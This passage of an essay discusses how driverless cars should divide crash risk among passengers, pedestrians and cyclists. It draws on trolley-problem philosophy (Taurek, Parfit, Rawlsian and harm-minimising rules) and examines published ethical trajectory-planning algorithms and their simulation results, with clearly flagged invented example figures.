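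The objection about risk is harder to answer. Keeling points out that a decision under risk depends on both how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. Trolley cases remove doubt about the likelihoods so that people can concentrate on the values. He argues that there is no point in calculating expected value before deciding what has value.

Davnall doubts that the two can be separated. She takes an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried, in which a city is deciding whether to build a new sports stadium and how much to spend on keeping the workers safe. If the city considers outcomes alone, it seems instead to be asking how much sport is worth a life, because construction might kill a worker.

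Driving has the same difficulty. Suppose that overtaking a cyclist saves a car's passengers one minute and has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist (both figures are invented). After 100 million overtakes, passengers have saved about 190 years in total and one cyclist, on average, has died. Almost everyone would allow overtaking but refuse to kill a cyclist to save strangers 190 years of waiting. People judge a small risk spread over many trips differently from a certain death, and a case with certain outcomes can't show how differently. So Keeling's reply shows that trolley cases are relevant to decisions about risk, but we also need cases in which the risk is small.

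His defence is weakest when philosophers try to turn trolley cases into software. Some have designed what Keeling calls collision optimisation algorithms, which take a description of a crash and return the permitted actions. Himmelreich objected that such explicit rules don't fit well with neural networks, which learn from examples. Keeling calls this objection decisive against the algorithms, and adds that they require information the car can't have, such as each person's chance of survival.

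Roff argues that a learning system would need hundreds or thousands of practice runs through trolley-like situations, and somebody would have to tell it which response was right each time. Philosophers disagree about which responses are right, and designers can't work that out from the mathematics.

Keeling avoids both problems by distinguishing a method for making decisions from a standard for judging them. A doctor can aim at patients' welfare without calculating it before every sentence she speaks. Similarly, engineers can use a moral standard to choose a car's goals and test its behaviour, even if the car never applies it. Roff's argument about training supports this more than it undermines it. If somebody has to tell the system what counts as right, somebody must first work that out, and imaginary cases are one way to start.

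Himmelreich also complains that a trolley case is settled by one person's verdict, when the real task is to find a compromise that society will accept. Keeling concedes that public acceptance is necessary but argues that it can't be enough, because a public can agree on an immoral rule.

Even Nyholm, an early critic of comparing crashes to trolley cases, now thinks the comparison almost has to be useful, because listing the differences between the two is itself a good way to find out what matters in a crash.

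### The gap beside a cyclist

In 2019 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who study public attitudes to driverless cars, connected the trolley problem with the bull bar in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. A bull bar is a rigid metal frame on the front of a vehicle. It protects the vehicle in a collision with a large animal but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. In the paper's abstract, they observe that a car designed only to avoid crashes has no basis for choosing between harms when it can't avoid one.

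A driver who fits a bull bar isn't choosing to injure anyone, and most vehicles that have one will never hit a pedestrian. After any single crash, it may be impossible to tell whether the pedestrian would have lived without it. But if a million drivers fit bull bars, some pedestrians will die who would otherwise have survived, while the people inside the vehicles benefit. This shift in risk from occupants to pedestrians can be seen only in the statistics.

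Driverless cars can shift risk in the same way by changing their position on the road. Suppose a car has a cyclist on its right and a lorry on its left. Moving left gives the cyclist more room but brings the car's passengers closer to the lorry. Moving right does the opposite. On any one trip, the car will almost certainly pass without touching either, so nobody notices that it made a choice.

Suppose that driverless cars do all the driving in the United States and pass a cyclist in this way once every 100 miles, or 32 billion times a year. The table uses invented risks for three positions.

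| Position of the car | Cyclists injured per 10 million passes | Car passengers injured per 10 million passes | Cyclists injured a year | Passengers injured a year | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 2 | 0.1 | 6,400 | 320 | 6,720 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.3 | 3,200 | 960 | 4,160 |
| Close to the lorry | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1,600 | 3,840 | 5,440 |

The middle position injures the fewest people. Moving the car from there towards the lorry spares 1,600 cyclists a year but injures another 2,880 passengers. A company may still prefer the position nearer the lorry because the passengers, unlike the cyclists, chose to ride in the car, or it may reject that position because the passengers are its customers. The choice changes the car's position by perhaps 20 centimetres, but it is a version of the trolley problem with thousands of people on each track.

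Carmakers have considered such settings for years. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a 2014 patent by Dmitri Dolgov, now Waymo's co-chief executive, and Chris Urmson. In the patent, a driverless car between a large truck and a small car on a freeway positions itself further from the truck. This presumably makes driving safer overall, because hitting the small car would do less damage. But over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without any of them having agreed to the exchange. The patent doesn't prove that any car on the road behaves this way.

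Following distance raises a similar problem. A car might leave a longer gap behind heavy vehicles, which do more damage in a collision, and a shorter one behind light vehicles. Light cars are often cheap, so the setting could lead to more crashes with people on low incomes, even though the engineers never considered income. Uber's one-second hold on emergency braking likewise shifted risk on every trip.

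People seem to see lane position as a moral question when asked about it. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* describes an experiment in which participants chose where a driverless car should drive between two other vehicles. They put it in the middle when both vehicles carried the same number of people, and closer to the one with fewer people when the numbers differed. The middle had the lowest total risk of an accident, so the participants accepted a higher risk of an accident to protect the larger group.

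Rare cases can also help us judge ordinary driving. Goodall imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car that maximises safety would always hit the one with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Many people find that unfair, because it punishes the careful rider. The case may never happen, but the same car could also give helmeted riders less room whenever it passes them. Someone who rejects the rule in the crash has a reason to reject it in passing too.

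An outsider would struggle to detect such a setting from one company's crash record. At the invented rates above, Waymo's whole fleet would injure a cyclist in this way about once every five years if its cars drove in the middle of the lane, and about once every ten years if they drove near the lorry. Telling the two positions apart by counting injuries could take decades. It is much easier to measure how much room the cars leave, which anyone can do with a camera beside a busy road.

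Any one driverless car will probably never have to choose between hitting five people and hitting one. But it divides risk among the people around it on every trip, and the engineers who set how far it stays from others have to decide how much one person's safety counts against another's.

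## Whether the car should save the greater number

The simplest way to weigh one person's safety against another's is to count everyone equally, so that a car endangers as few people as possible. The life of each of the five people in the lane matters no less because four others might die too. On this view, the car in the opening case should swerve if doing so would in fact save five people and kill one.

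The American philosopher John Taurek denied that it is better, other things being equal, to save five people than one.

### Taurek's coin toss

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, discusses Foot's case of a scarce drug that can save either one patient or five others. If all six were strangers to him, he would toss a coin to give each of them a 50% chance of being saved. He would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

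Taurek's argument starts from the case in which the drug belongs to David, who he thinks may keep it. If somebody tells David that five deaths would be worse than his, he can ask for whom they would be worse. Each of the six would lose their own life by dying, but nobody would lose five lives. Taurek would save five equally valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because together they are worth five times as much to him. With people, he considers what each person stands to lose, which is the same for all six. He argues that if David does no wrong by keeping the drug, another owner does no wrong by giving it to David, so nobody has a general duty to save the five.

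Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rejects Taurek's step from what David may do to save himself to what everyone else may do. Most of us think people may give some priority to their own lives, but only the person whose life it is has that permission. A man may perhaps keep his own arm rather than save a stranger's life. It doesn't follow that a third person, who could save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm without losing anything, may choose the arm. Taurek accepted that it does follow, which most readers will find harder to believe than that the number of people saved matters.

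Parfit also defends adding up harms. Taurek had pointed out that many people's minor headaches never add up to anyone having a migraine. That is true, but a person who has fifty headaches in a year suffers more than if he had only one, although he never feels all fifty at once. If we can add up one person's suffering at different times, Parfit sees no reason why we can't add up the suffering of different people.

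Thomas Scanlon and Frances Kamm tried to answer Taurek without adding up different people's claims. Suppose a rescuer can save either of two strangers, but not both, and tosses a coin. Then a third stranger joins one side. If the rescuer still tosses the coin, he decides as he would have without her. She can complain on her own behalf that her life made no difference to the decision, even though each of the other two lives was enough to balance the other. So her life should break the tie, and so should each further person's.

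Taurek's defenders can reply that the coin gives the third stranger the same 50% chance of rescue as everyone else. They can add that her life breaks the tie only when combined with the life of the person beside her, so the argument may be adding people up after all. Tyler Doggett criticized Kamm's and Scanlon's arguments in a 2009 paper, so philosophers have not settled the matter. I think the third stranger still has a good complaint. A coin toss treats the people as equals, but it gives the rescuer no reason to prefer that more of them survive.

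Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, argues that we don't have to choose between counting people and giving them equal chances, because both matter. One compromise is a weighted lottery, which favours the five in proportion to their number. A car's software could easily run such a lottery. If whoever the car hits is certain to die, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Chance that the car swerves | Risk to each of the five | Risk to the one | Expected deaths |
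|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay in lane | 0 | 100% | 0 | 5 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 5/6 | 17% | 83% | 1.67 |
| Always swerve | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Flipping a coin would kill two more people on average each time than always swerving. That is a lot to accept for the sake of equal chances, especially since where people are standing is usually already largely a matter of chance. A car that acted randomly would also be harder to test, and the people in front of it couldn't guess which way to jump.

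### Not knowing which of the six you will be

Taurek himself accepted that a policy could favour the greater number. He imagined a volcanic island with one rescue ship, many people stranded in the north and a handful in the south. He thought the captain may have a duty to go north first, but only because the ship belongs to all the islanders. If no one knew where they would be during an eruption, they could all agree in advance to save the most people, since that would give each person the best chance of rescue.

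The same reasoning applies to the car. Suppose you know you will be one of the six people in the opening case and are equally likely to be any of them. If the car stays in its lane, your chance of death is 5/6. If it swerves, your chance is 1/6. You would choose the swerve out of self-interest alone, without deciding whether five deaths are worse than one.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the general form of this argument in 1953. If there are N places in a society and you have the same chance of occupying each, then

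your expected utility = Σ (1/N) × Uᵢ = the average utility

where Uᵢ is how well off the person in place i would be. Choosing what is best for yourself is therefore the same as choosing the highest average.

In the German paper *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (2016), Hevelke and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin examined whether cars should weigh potential victims against each other to minimise injuries. One of their central concerns was that such a rule might raise the risk for particular groups. In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018), Hübner and White credit the argument from equal chances to Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who used it in 2017 to defend a harm-minimising rule for every car.

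People's chances of being in each place are not equal, but the argument can still hold when they are quite unequal. Let q be the probability that you will be the one rather than one of the five. Staying in lane kills you with probability 1 − q and swerving kills you with probability q, so you should prefer swerving whenever q is below one half. But a postwoman who walks her round alone might have a q of 0.9, and for her the rule raises the risk of death in such a case from 10% to 90%.

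Taurek saw this difficulty in his example of an island whose residents jointly pay for a rescue ship. If most of them live in the north, the few in the south know that a policy of saving the greater number will seldom help them. They could reasonably ask to pay less for the ship or to receive some other benefit in return.

A pedestrian who never rides in driverless cars has a similar complaint about a rule that lets a car swerve into him to save its five passengers. The rule puts him at risk for the benefit of people who use a service he doesn't use.

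One reply is that driverless cars make the pedestrian safer overall. Waymo's cars have so few injury crashes with pedestrians that, even if a new rule increased the number by half, he would be far safer than he is among human drivers. This is a good reason for him to welcome the cars but not to accept the rule, because cars that never swerved into him would make him safer still.

Hübner and White object to the argument even when everyone's chances are equal, because it would also justify John Harris's survival lottery. In Harris's 1975 thought experiment, everyone has a number. Whenever one healthy person's organs could save two or more patients, a computer draws a number and doctors kill the person who has it. Most people find the lottery abhorrent, even though it would cut your risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3 if you were equally likely to be any of three people, two dying and one healthy.

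A defender of the swerve can answer that the healthy person is in no danger until the computer picks him, whereas a car that can't stop is already a danger to someone. That difference seems to matter morally, but someone thinking only of their own chances couldn't give it as a reason, because they are as likely to be the healthy person, or the bystander, as anyone else. So equal chances can support a rule only if it is acceptable on other grounds.

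### Helping whoever would be worst off

The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society, but he thought they would be more cautious and arrange society's main institutions so that the worst-off group did as well as possible. Derek Leben applied this idea to driverless cars in 2017. As Keeling describes it, the car estimates everyone's chance of survival under each manoeuvre, finds the lowest chance under each, and picks the manoeuvre where that chance is highest.

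Suppose braking in lane gives each of five people a 60% chance of survival, while swerving spares them but gives one other person only a 20% chance. Braking leads to 5 × 0.4 = 2 expected deaths and swerving to 0.8, so a harm-minimising car swerves. Under Leben's rule, the car brakes because the worst-off person then has a 60% chance of survival instead of 20%. Many people will find that attractive because it spreads the danger over several people who will probably live, rather than putting it all on one person who will probably die.

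But the rule gives the same answer even when hardly anyone would survive. If the five would have a 10% chance of surviving and the one a 9% chance, the car still brakes and hits the five. That raises the lowest chance of survival by one percentage point, but results in 4.5 expected deaths instead of 0.91. If nobody could survive being hit, the lowest chance is zero either way and the rule needs a tie-break. A natural tie-break compares the next-worst-off people, which favours swerving because that kills only one person. The car would then spare the five if they had no chance of surviving a collision, but hit them if they had a 1% chance and the one had none.

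Keeling (2018) rejected Leben's Rawlsian rule in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. He later objected that such algorithms need information a car can't have, which is a bigger problem for Leben's rule than for one that adds up everyone's risk. Under Leben's rule, a bad estimate for a single half-hidden person can decide the manoeuvre, instead of being only one part of a total.

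Parfit also urges caution about using the principle this way, because Rawls would not have applied it to individuals and because "worst off" should describe a person's whole life. Suppose a doctor can spare either one patient a day of agony or many others a day of minor pain, but those others were in agony yesterday. Over both days, the one patient would suffer no more than any of the others. A car has no information about people's lives before the crash, so it can only identify the person who would fare worst in the crash itself.

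### Does a car that stays in its lane kill the five?

Counting deaths may be the wrong approach if swerving kills one person, while staying in the lane merely fails to save five. Jenkins (2016), in *The "good enough" ethical setting for self-driving cars*, suggests that a court might see it that way. A judge could say that the swerving car steered into somebody, while the other car at least was not aimed at anyone.

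Foot thought a tram driver who must kill either one person or five should kill the one. Hübner and White doubt that this applies to whoever designs the car's software. They think the designer is arguably closer to Thomson's bystander, who is not driving and would only be letting the five die if he did nothing.

I think Foot's view fits a company like Waymo better. Waymo built the car's driving system, sent the car into the street and takes the fare. If the car ran down five people in its lane, few would accept that the company had merely failed to rescue them. It makes little difference that the engineers made the decision months earlier. A man who sets a trap kills the person who later steps into it, even if he is asleep at the time. A public authority that writes the rule is more like the bystander because it did not send the car out, although it did allow the car on the road.

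The answer changes when the danger comes from something other than the car. In Keeling's case of the motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd, a driverless car can either brake and let people die or accelerate into the motorcyclist and kill him. Here Foot's distinction gives the company a strong reason not to have the car hit him. Some cases fall in between, such as the Cruise crash in San Francisco, where a human driver created the emergency but the Cruise still ran over the woman.

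It is also hard to distinguish acting from doing nothing in the software. Jenkins points out that inaction can be a decision too, as when a doctor kills a patient by withholding treatment. The car in the opening case is on a bend, so it has to turn its wheels to stay in its lane and hit the five. If it did nothing, it would leave the road. "Staying on course" therefore means following the path that road users expect, and any special importance it has comes from that expectation rather than from the car's inaction.

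### People who were never in danger

Even if the company would be killing someone either way, the one person may have a stronger claim to protection than the five. In an example Thomson gave in 1976, a trolley is heading for five railway workers who know the danger and earn extra pay for it. The mayor has invited a man to picnic on the other track and assured him that the place is safe. Thomson thought the mayor should not turn the trolley towards the man.

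Hübner and White think a pedestrian on the pavement, or someone sitting in a roadside café, is in much the same position as the man having a picnic. These people reasonably expect to be safe, have not entered the traffic, and get no benefit from the ride. So Hübner and White would forbid a car to draw uninvolved people into a crash, however many others that would save, and would minimise harm only among the people already involved.

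They offer two ways to decide who is uninvolved. One asks whether the car would have missed the person if it had kept to its course. The other asks whether the person has accepted the risks of traffic. The answers often differ:

| Person | Judged by the car's course | Judged by accepted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the pavement beside the road | Uninvolved | Uninvolved |
| Driver in the next lane | Uninvolved | Involved |
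| Pedestrian on a pavement that the car is already skidding towards | Involved | Uninvolved |
| Passenger who would get hurt only if the car swerved into a wall | Uninvolved | Involved |

Hübner and White don't choose between the two tests, which give opposite answers in the last row. Suppose a car can either hit five people in the road or swerve into a wall and kill its only passenger. The passenger is uninvolved if the test is the car's course, so the car must not sacrifice him. He is involved if the test is accepted risk, so the car should hit the wall.

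Such a constraint helps other road users predict what the car will do. A car that never leaves its lane is easier to share a street with than one that recalculates the total harm at every moment. Hübner and White also say that a fixed constraint works better under uncertainty, because it depends less on calculating consequences.

That is true only up to a point. Suppose that swerving would certainly save five people but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone on the pavement. A constraint that forbids even this swerve is very hard to defend, and strictly applied it would rule out driving past pedestrians at all. If the constraint allows some risk, somebody has to decide how much. It would then work more like a very heavy weight on an uninvolved person's safety than an absolute ban.

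An ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry, the BMVI, adopted a similar principle, that people who help create the risks of mobility may not sacrifice those who don't. The principle is as much about fairness as about rights. Passengers get a journey and the company gets its fare, so they have less cause to complain about bearing some of the danger than a person who gets neither.

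John Harris, the inventor of the survival lottery, objected in 2020 to the idea that a car should "target" some people rather than others. According to Nyholm, Harris thinks decisions about life and death should come from slow legal and moral deliberation, and that machines should not be able to condemn people. This is a good objection to letting a car judge what people deserve, but it is weaker against a rule that legislators have debated at length and that applies regardless of who the people are.

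### The case for protecting passengers

In Taurek's example, David may keep a drug that he owns and needs to survive, even though it could save five other people. By the same reasoning, a human driver need not drive off a cliff to save five strangers. Parfit's reply to Taurek applies to driverless cars too. A passenger may put his own life first, but that permission does not automatically pass to the company that programs the car, because its engineers will be safe either way.

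The company might have a different reason to favour its passengers. Keeling mentions that manufacturers may have a special duty to them, as doctors have to their patients. Such a duty can justify spending more on a passenger's safety than on a stranger's. It is less clear that the duty can justify transferring a danger from the passenger to the stranger, since a bodyguard, for example, may not push somebody else under a falling brick to save his client.

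Thomson later made the same point. In 2008 she gave the bystander a third option, turning the trolley onto himself. She argued that if he isn't willing to die to save the five, he has no right to make the workman die for them, and she withdrew her earlier view that he may throw the switch. This suggests that a passenger who would refuse to hit a wall to save five people should not want his car to hit a stranger to save them.

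Self-interest also gives people a reason not to put passengers first, if everyone else's car follows the same rule. Suppose that, over some long period, every car has to choose once between injuring its one passenger and injuring two pedestrians, and that everyone rides and walks equally often. The table shows how many injuries you should expect.

| | Everyone else's car minimises harm | Everyone else's car protects its passenger |
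|---|---|---|
| Your car minimises harm | 1 | 3 |
| Your car protects you | 0 | 2 |

Whatever other people do, you are better off if your own car protects you. But if every car protects its passenger, each person can expect two injuries, instead of the one they would expect if every car minimised harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which choices that are sensible for each person leave everyone worse off. Hübner and White say Gogoll and Müller concluded that a single rule should bind every car. That conclusion depends on people's situations being similar, though. Someone who rides everywhere and never walks would expect no injuries if every car protected its passenger, and one if every car minimised harm.

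A more practical argument for protecting passengers is that people may refuse to use a car that might sacrifice them. If the cars are much safer than human drivers, a rule that discourages people from using them could lead to more deaths than it prevents. This argument gives passengers no special moral claim, and its strength depends on whether people would behave as they tell researchers they would.

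Passengers have the strongest claim to protection when somebody else has caused the danger. Jenkins imagines a driver who plays chicken with a driverless car by driving straight at it on the wrong side of the road. It seems unfair to endanger the law-abiding passengers to spare him, so Jenkins considers a rule that gives less weight to harm to lawbreakers. He acknowledges that somebody would then have to decide how much less weight to give a driver slightly over the speed limit. The car would also have to establish fault in a fraction of a second, and might treat a child who runs into the road as a lawbreaker. Harris's worry about machines that punish people seems most justified here.

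### Where the views agree

All of these views put people before property, so a car with nobody on board should hit a wall rather than a cyclist. The German commission also gives protecting human life the highest priority when danger is unavoidable. A car can still endanger someone by mistake, for example if it treats a parked van as property when someone is asleep inside.

They also all favour braking as early as possible, because this usually lowers the risk to everyone, so nobody has a complaint. The exception is when another vehicle is close behind, because hard braking then shifts some of the risk to the people in it.

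The disagreements appear when braking can't prevent a death. In every case in the next table, five people are standing in the lane, and whoever bears the impact is certain to die.

| View | The car could swerve into one person on the pavement | The car could swerve into a wall and kill its one passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | Swerve | Swerve |
| Taurek's equal chances | Toss a coin | Toss a coin |
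| Help the worst off, with the tie-break | Swerve | Swerve |
| Protect the uninvolved, judged by the car's course | Stay | Stay |
| Protect the uninvolved, judged by accepted risk | Stay | Swerve |
| Protect passengers first | No answer, since the passenger is safe either way | Stay |

Much of this disagreement can disappear when outcomes are less certain. In the earlier example of a one-in-ten risk to each of the five against a nine-in-ten risk to the one, braking in lane has the fewest expected deaths, gives the worst-off person the best chance and endangers no uninvolved person. Taurek compared what each individual stands to lose, so even he would have had little reason to toss a coin.

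## How a rule for dividing risk is written into software

Software can follow one of these views only if somebody writes it as a calculation. The planner already estimates the risk to each person on each trajectory, so a rule for dividing risk is a way of comparing one trajectory's list of risks with another's.

### Three trajectories and three answers

Suppose a car with one passenger comes upon two pedestrians in its lane, with a cyclist to its right and a parked lorry to its left. Each of its three remaining trajectories endangers someone. The table gives invented estimates of each person's risk, with severity on a scale from 0 to 1.

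| Trajectory | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake straight | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Swerve right | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Swerve left | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

A harm-minimising car swerves right, because that gives the lowest total risk, 0.15. A car that protects whoever is worst off swerves left, because then nobody bears a risk above 0.06. A car that is not allowed to add risk to the uninvolved cyclist brakes in its lane.

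An error of a few hundredths in a risk estimate can change any of these answers. If the cyclist's risk from the right-hand swerve is really 0.19, swerving left has the lowest total. If braking reduces each pedestrian's risk to 0.07, braking has the lowest total, at 0.14. The worst-off rule switches to braking if the passenger's risk near the lorry is 0.11 instead of 0.06. And if braking carries a risk of even 0.01 to the cyclist, the third rule forbids all three trajectories, unless someone has set a threshold below which a risk counts as zero.

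Errors of this size are easy to make. A risk of 0.15 might come from a 30% chance of a collision with a severity of 0.5, but if the chance is really 38%, the risk would be 0.19. The car also replans many times a second, so it could begin one swerve and then switch to the other.

An engineer can guard against this by letting the car swerve only when swerving beats braking by a clear margin. With a margin of 0.1 on the total, this car would brake. The margin reduces the effect of bad estimates, but it also shifts risk from people beside the lane to people in it.

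### An algorithm that combines several principles

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, blend several principles instead of choosing a single rule. Their program, written at the Technical University of Munich, uses this blend to score each trajectory, and the car takes the one with the lowest score.

The program first generates many trajectories. A neural network predicts where each other road user will be, as a spread of positions around the likeliest path, and the program uses that spread to calculate the probability p of a collision at each moment. It then estimates the harm H with an injury-risk curve based on American crash records. The main input is the sudden change in a road user's speed:

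Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m and v are the masses and speeds of the two parties, A and B, and α is the angle between their directions. If an 1,800 kg car at 20 mph hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 19 mph and the car's by less than 1 mph. The program therefore assigns far more harm to the pedestrian than to the passenger. It takes no account of age, gender or damage to property.

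A person's risk on a trajectory is the highest value that p × H reaches along it. Adding up the values for successive moments would count the same possible collision many times.

Next, the program sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity and chooses only from the highest level available. A trajectory is fully valid only if its risk is below the maximum acceptable risk. For example, a car behind a cyclist may overtake only if the risk is below this maximum, and otherwise has to wait.

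In a forced choice, every trajectory may be above the ceiling, which then rules nothing out. At that point the program drops comfort and progress from the cost and compares the trajectories on risk alone:

cost = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The three weights, w_B, w_E and w_M, determine how much each principle counts. The four terms are:

- J_B, the average of everyone's risk, which is lowest when the total is lowest.
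- J_E, the average difference in risk between two people, taken over every possible pair.
- J_M = (greatest harm)^γ, where the greatest harm is the worst that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and γ is at least 1.
- J_R, a discount for people who are responsible for the danger.

To apply this to the earlier example, suppose the greatest harm is 0.2 if the car brakes, 0.5 if it swerves right and 0.3 if it swerves left. If all the weights are 1 and nobody is responsible, the costs are:

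| | Brake straight | Swerve right | Swerve left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk, J_B | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.045 |
| Average difference, J_E | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.020 |
| Greatest harm | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Cost with γ = 1 | 0.317 | 0.613 | 0.365 |
| Cost with γ = 3 | 0.125 | 0.238 | 0.092 |

The car brakes if γ is 1 and swerves left if γ is 3. Raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so a higher γ gives less weight to a terrible but unlikely injury. In this case, a seemingly technical setting determines whether the car endangers its passenger.

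The equality term can also favor a trajectory that endangers more people and helps no one. Suppose another trajectory gave all four people a risk of 0.10, with the same greatest harm as braking. The pedestrians would be no safer than under braking, and the other two people would be in more danger. Yet with equal weights this trajectory would have a lower total than braking, because the average risk rises by 0.05 while the average difference in risk falls by 0.067. A smaller weight on equality prevents this.

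The responsibility term can also change the result. Each person has a responsibility rᵢ, from 0 to just under 1, and the discount grows with rᵢ times their risk. Suppose the two pedestrians ran out against a red light and each has a responsibility of 0.5. If their risks count for half, the totals are 0.10 for braking, 0.13 for swerving left and 0.15 for swerving right. Braking now has the lowest total, which swerving right had before.

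The program assigns responsibility by calculating the area that each person could reach while obeying traffic law. Someone who is hit outside that area has probably broken a rule. Drivers also bear a small responsibility however they behave, because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of each rᵢ to later research. They accept that a car can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

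The published formula for this term appears to contain a slip. It divides the total risk by the number of people but does not divide the discount. In a scene with four people, the car could then lower its cost by endangering anyone whose responsibility was above a quarter. The paper's explanation rules that out, so the discount presumably needs to be divided too.

### What the Munich simulations found

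Geisslinger and colleagues tested the program in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of simulated traffic scenes, some based on recordings of real roads and others designed by hand to be dangerous. They left out responsibility and gave the other principles equal weight. They compared the program with a selfish version that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk.

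They then looked at the 100 highest risks in each group of road users. Pedestrians and cyclists faced clearly lower risks with the blended version than with the selfish one, and the car's own risk was similar in both. Both versions had lower risks than the standard one.

But these risks are the program's own estimates, which it is designed to lower, so the harm in the simulated crashes is a more independent check. The blended and selfish versions caused about the same amount of harm to people outside the car. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes. This is plausible, but it leaves them with little evidence that the program prevents injuries.

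Geisslinger (2024) reports in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* that the other road users in the simulations follow fixed paths and never react to the car, so some crashes happen that a real driver would prevent. The hand-made scenes are also unusually hard. The winning programs in a 2023 competition solved only 36% of the scenarios in one phase and 50% in the next.

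The simulated car has limits on acceleration and steering but follows its planned trajectory exactly. That removes the danger of losing control, Davnall's main objection to swerving. Such a test can compare rules for dividing risk, but it can't show that a real car should swerve.

Geisslinger also tested the principles one at a time. The version based only on the greatest possible harm produced the highest risks, for the car and for everyone else. Ignoring probability means accepting a very likely minor injury to avoid a very unlikely serious one.

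To choose weights, Geisslinger ran an online survey with nine questions in which people compared pairs of trajectories. After he excluded anyone who had answered a question in less than two seconds, 247 people remained, mostly men in their twenties and mostly from Germany. The average weights from their answers were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the greatest harm and 11.7% for equality. A blend of the three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random.

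So the blend fits how these people chose, although they differed widely and the average may match few of them. The low weight on equality avoids endangering two extra people for no benefit. In the three-trajectory example, the survey's weights lead to the same manoeuvres as equal weights, so γ still matters more than the participants' preferences.

Philosophers have questioned whether such principles can be mixed at all. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich program in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises their objection that some of the principles are out of context and can directly oppose each other.

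The second complaint is true, but it isn't decisive, because people also weigh principles that conflict. The first is harder to answer, because the program takes Rawls's principle for a whole society and applies it to the greatest harm in one possible collision. In the example, even the two simple versions give different results, since comparing the highest risk favours swerving left, while comparing the greatest harm favours braking.

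### Whose estimate of the risk?

A driver may see a danger that nobody else sees. Tolksdorf and colleagues, researchers in the Netherlands and Germany, describe a driverless car that passes through another driver's blind spot and then moves in front. The driverless car has tracked the other vehicle throughout, and its software rates the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver is taken by surprise.

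They argue that earlier planners, including the Munich program, calculate risk only from the driverless car's perspective. This criticism is fair about uncertainty. They also say the Munich program ignores differences in severity between the two parties, which seems wrong, since its speed-change formula depends on each party's mass.

Their own planner calculates each risk twice, once with the car's uncertainty about the other road user and once with the other road user's uncertainty about the car. It can minimise the first (egoistic), the second (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective). They simulated 683 CommonRoad scenarios, 547 at T-junctions and the rest involving merging or motorway driving. They ran each scenario seven times to cover different settings.

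The collective setting reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic setting, and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of another vehicle, while the collective car waited for it. The altruistic setting had the worst overall result because it put the car in much more danger without making others consistently safer.

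Being predictable also helped the car. It merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily tell what it would do, but slowed down and took a wider gap further back when they were less sure.

These percentages measure estimated risk, including the risk created when another driver is surprised, so a 22% reduction does not mean 22% fewer injuries. The researchers had to set other drivers' uncertainty to low, moderate or high by hand, because there are few good models of it. A real car would have to guess whether another driver had noticed it.

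### Learning from costs and from people

A program can learn to drive through trial and error instead of comparing trajectories with a formula during the drive. In this method, called reinforcement learning, the program tries actions in a simulator and receives points for the results. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a program called EthicAR on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes that Waymo had released to researchers, and tested it on 75 others.

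EthicAR earns points for making progress and driving smoothly, but it must also keep its accumulated cost below a limit:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ η

In ethical mode, the cost combines average risk, inequality and greatest harm, as in the Munich program, while in selfish mode it covers only the car's own risk. The table gives the average risks at the strictest limit, η = 0.6. The standard program in the last row was trained without a risk cost.

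| Program | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| EthicAR, ethical mode | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| EthicAR, selfish mode | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |

The ethical mode was better for everyone here, including the car. In one scene, the standard program tried to pass a cyclist on a narrow road with a queue of oncoming traffic, while EthicAR stayed behind. Waiting was safer for both the car and the cyclist, so the scene did not test how EthicAR would divide risk when lowering it for one would raise it for the other. At the loosest limit, however, the car's risk was lower in the selfish mode (0.025) than in the ethical mode (0.031).

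Training a program to reduce the risk to other people did not guarantee that it would protect them. A simpler program, without EthicAR's memory of past moments, failed to learn this goal well and put others at more risk in ethical mode (0.213) than in selfish mode (0.158).

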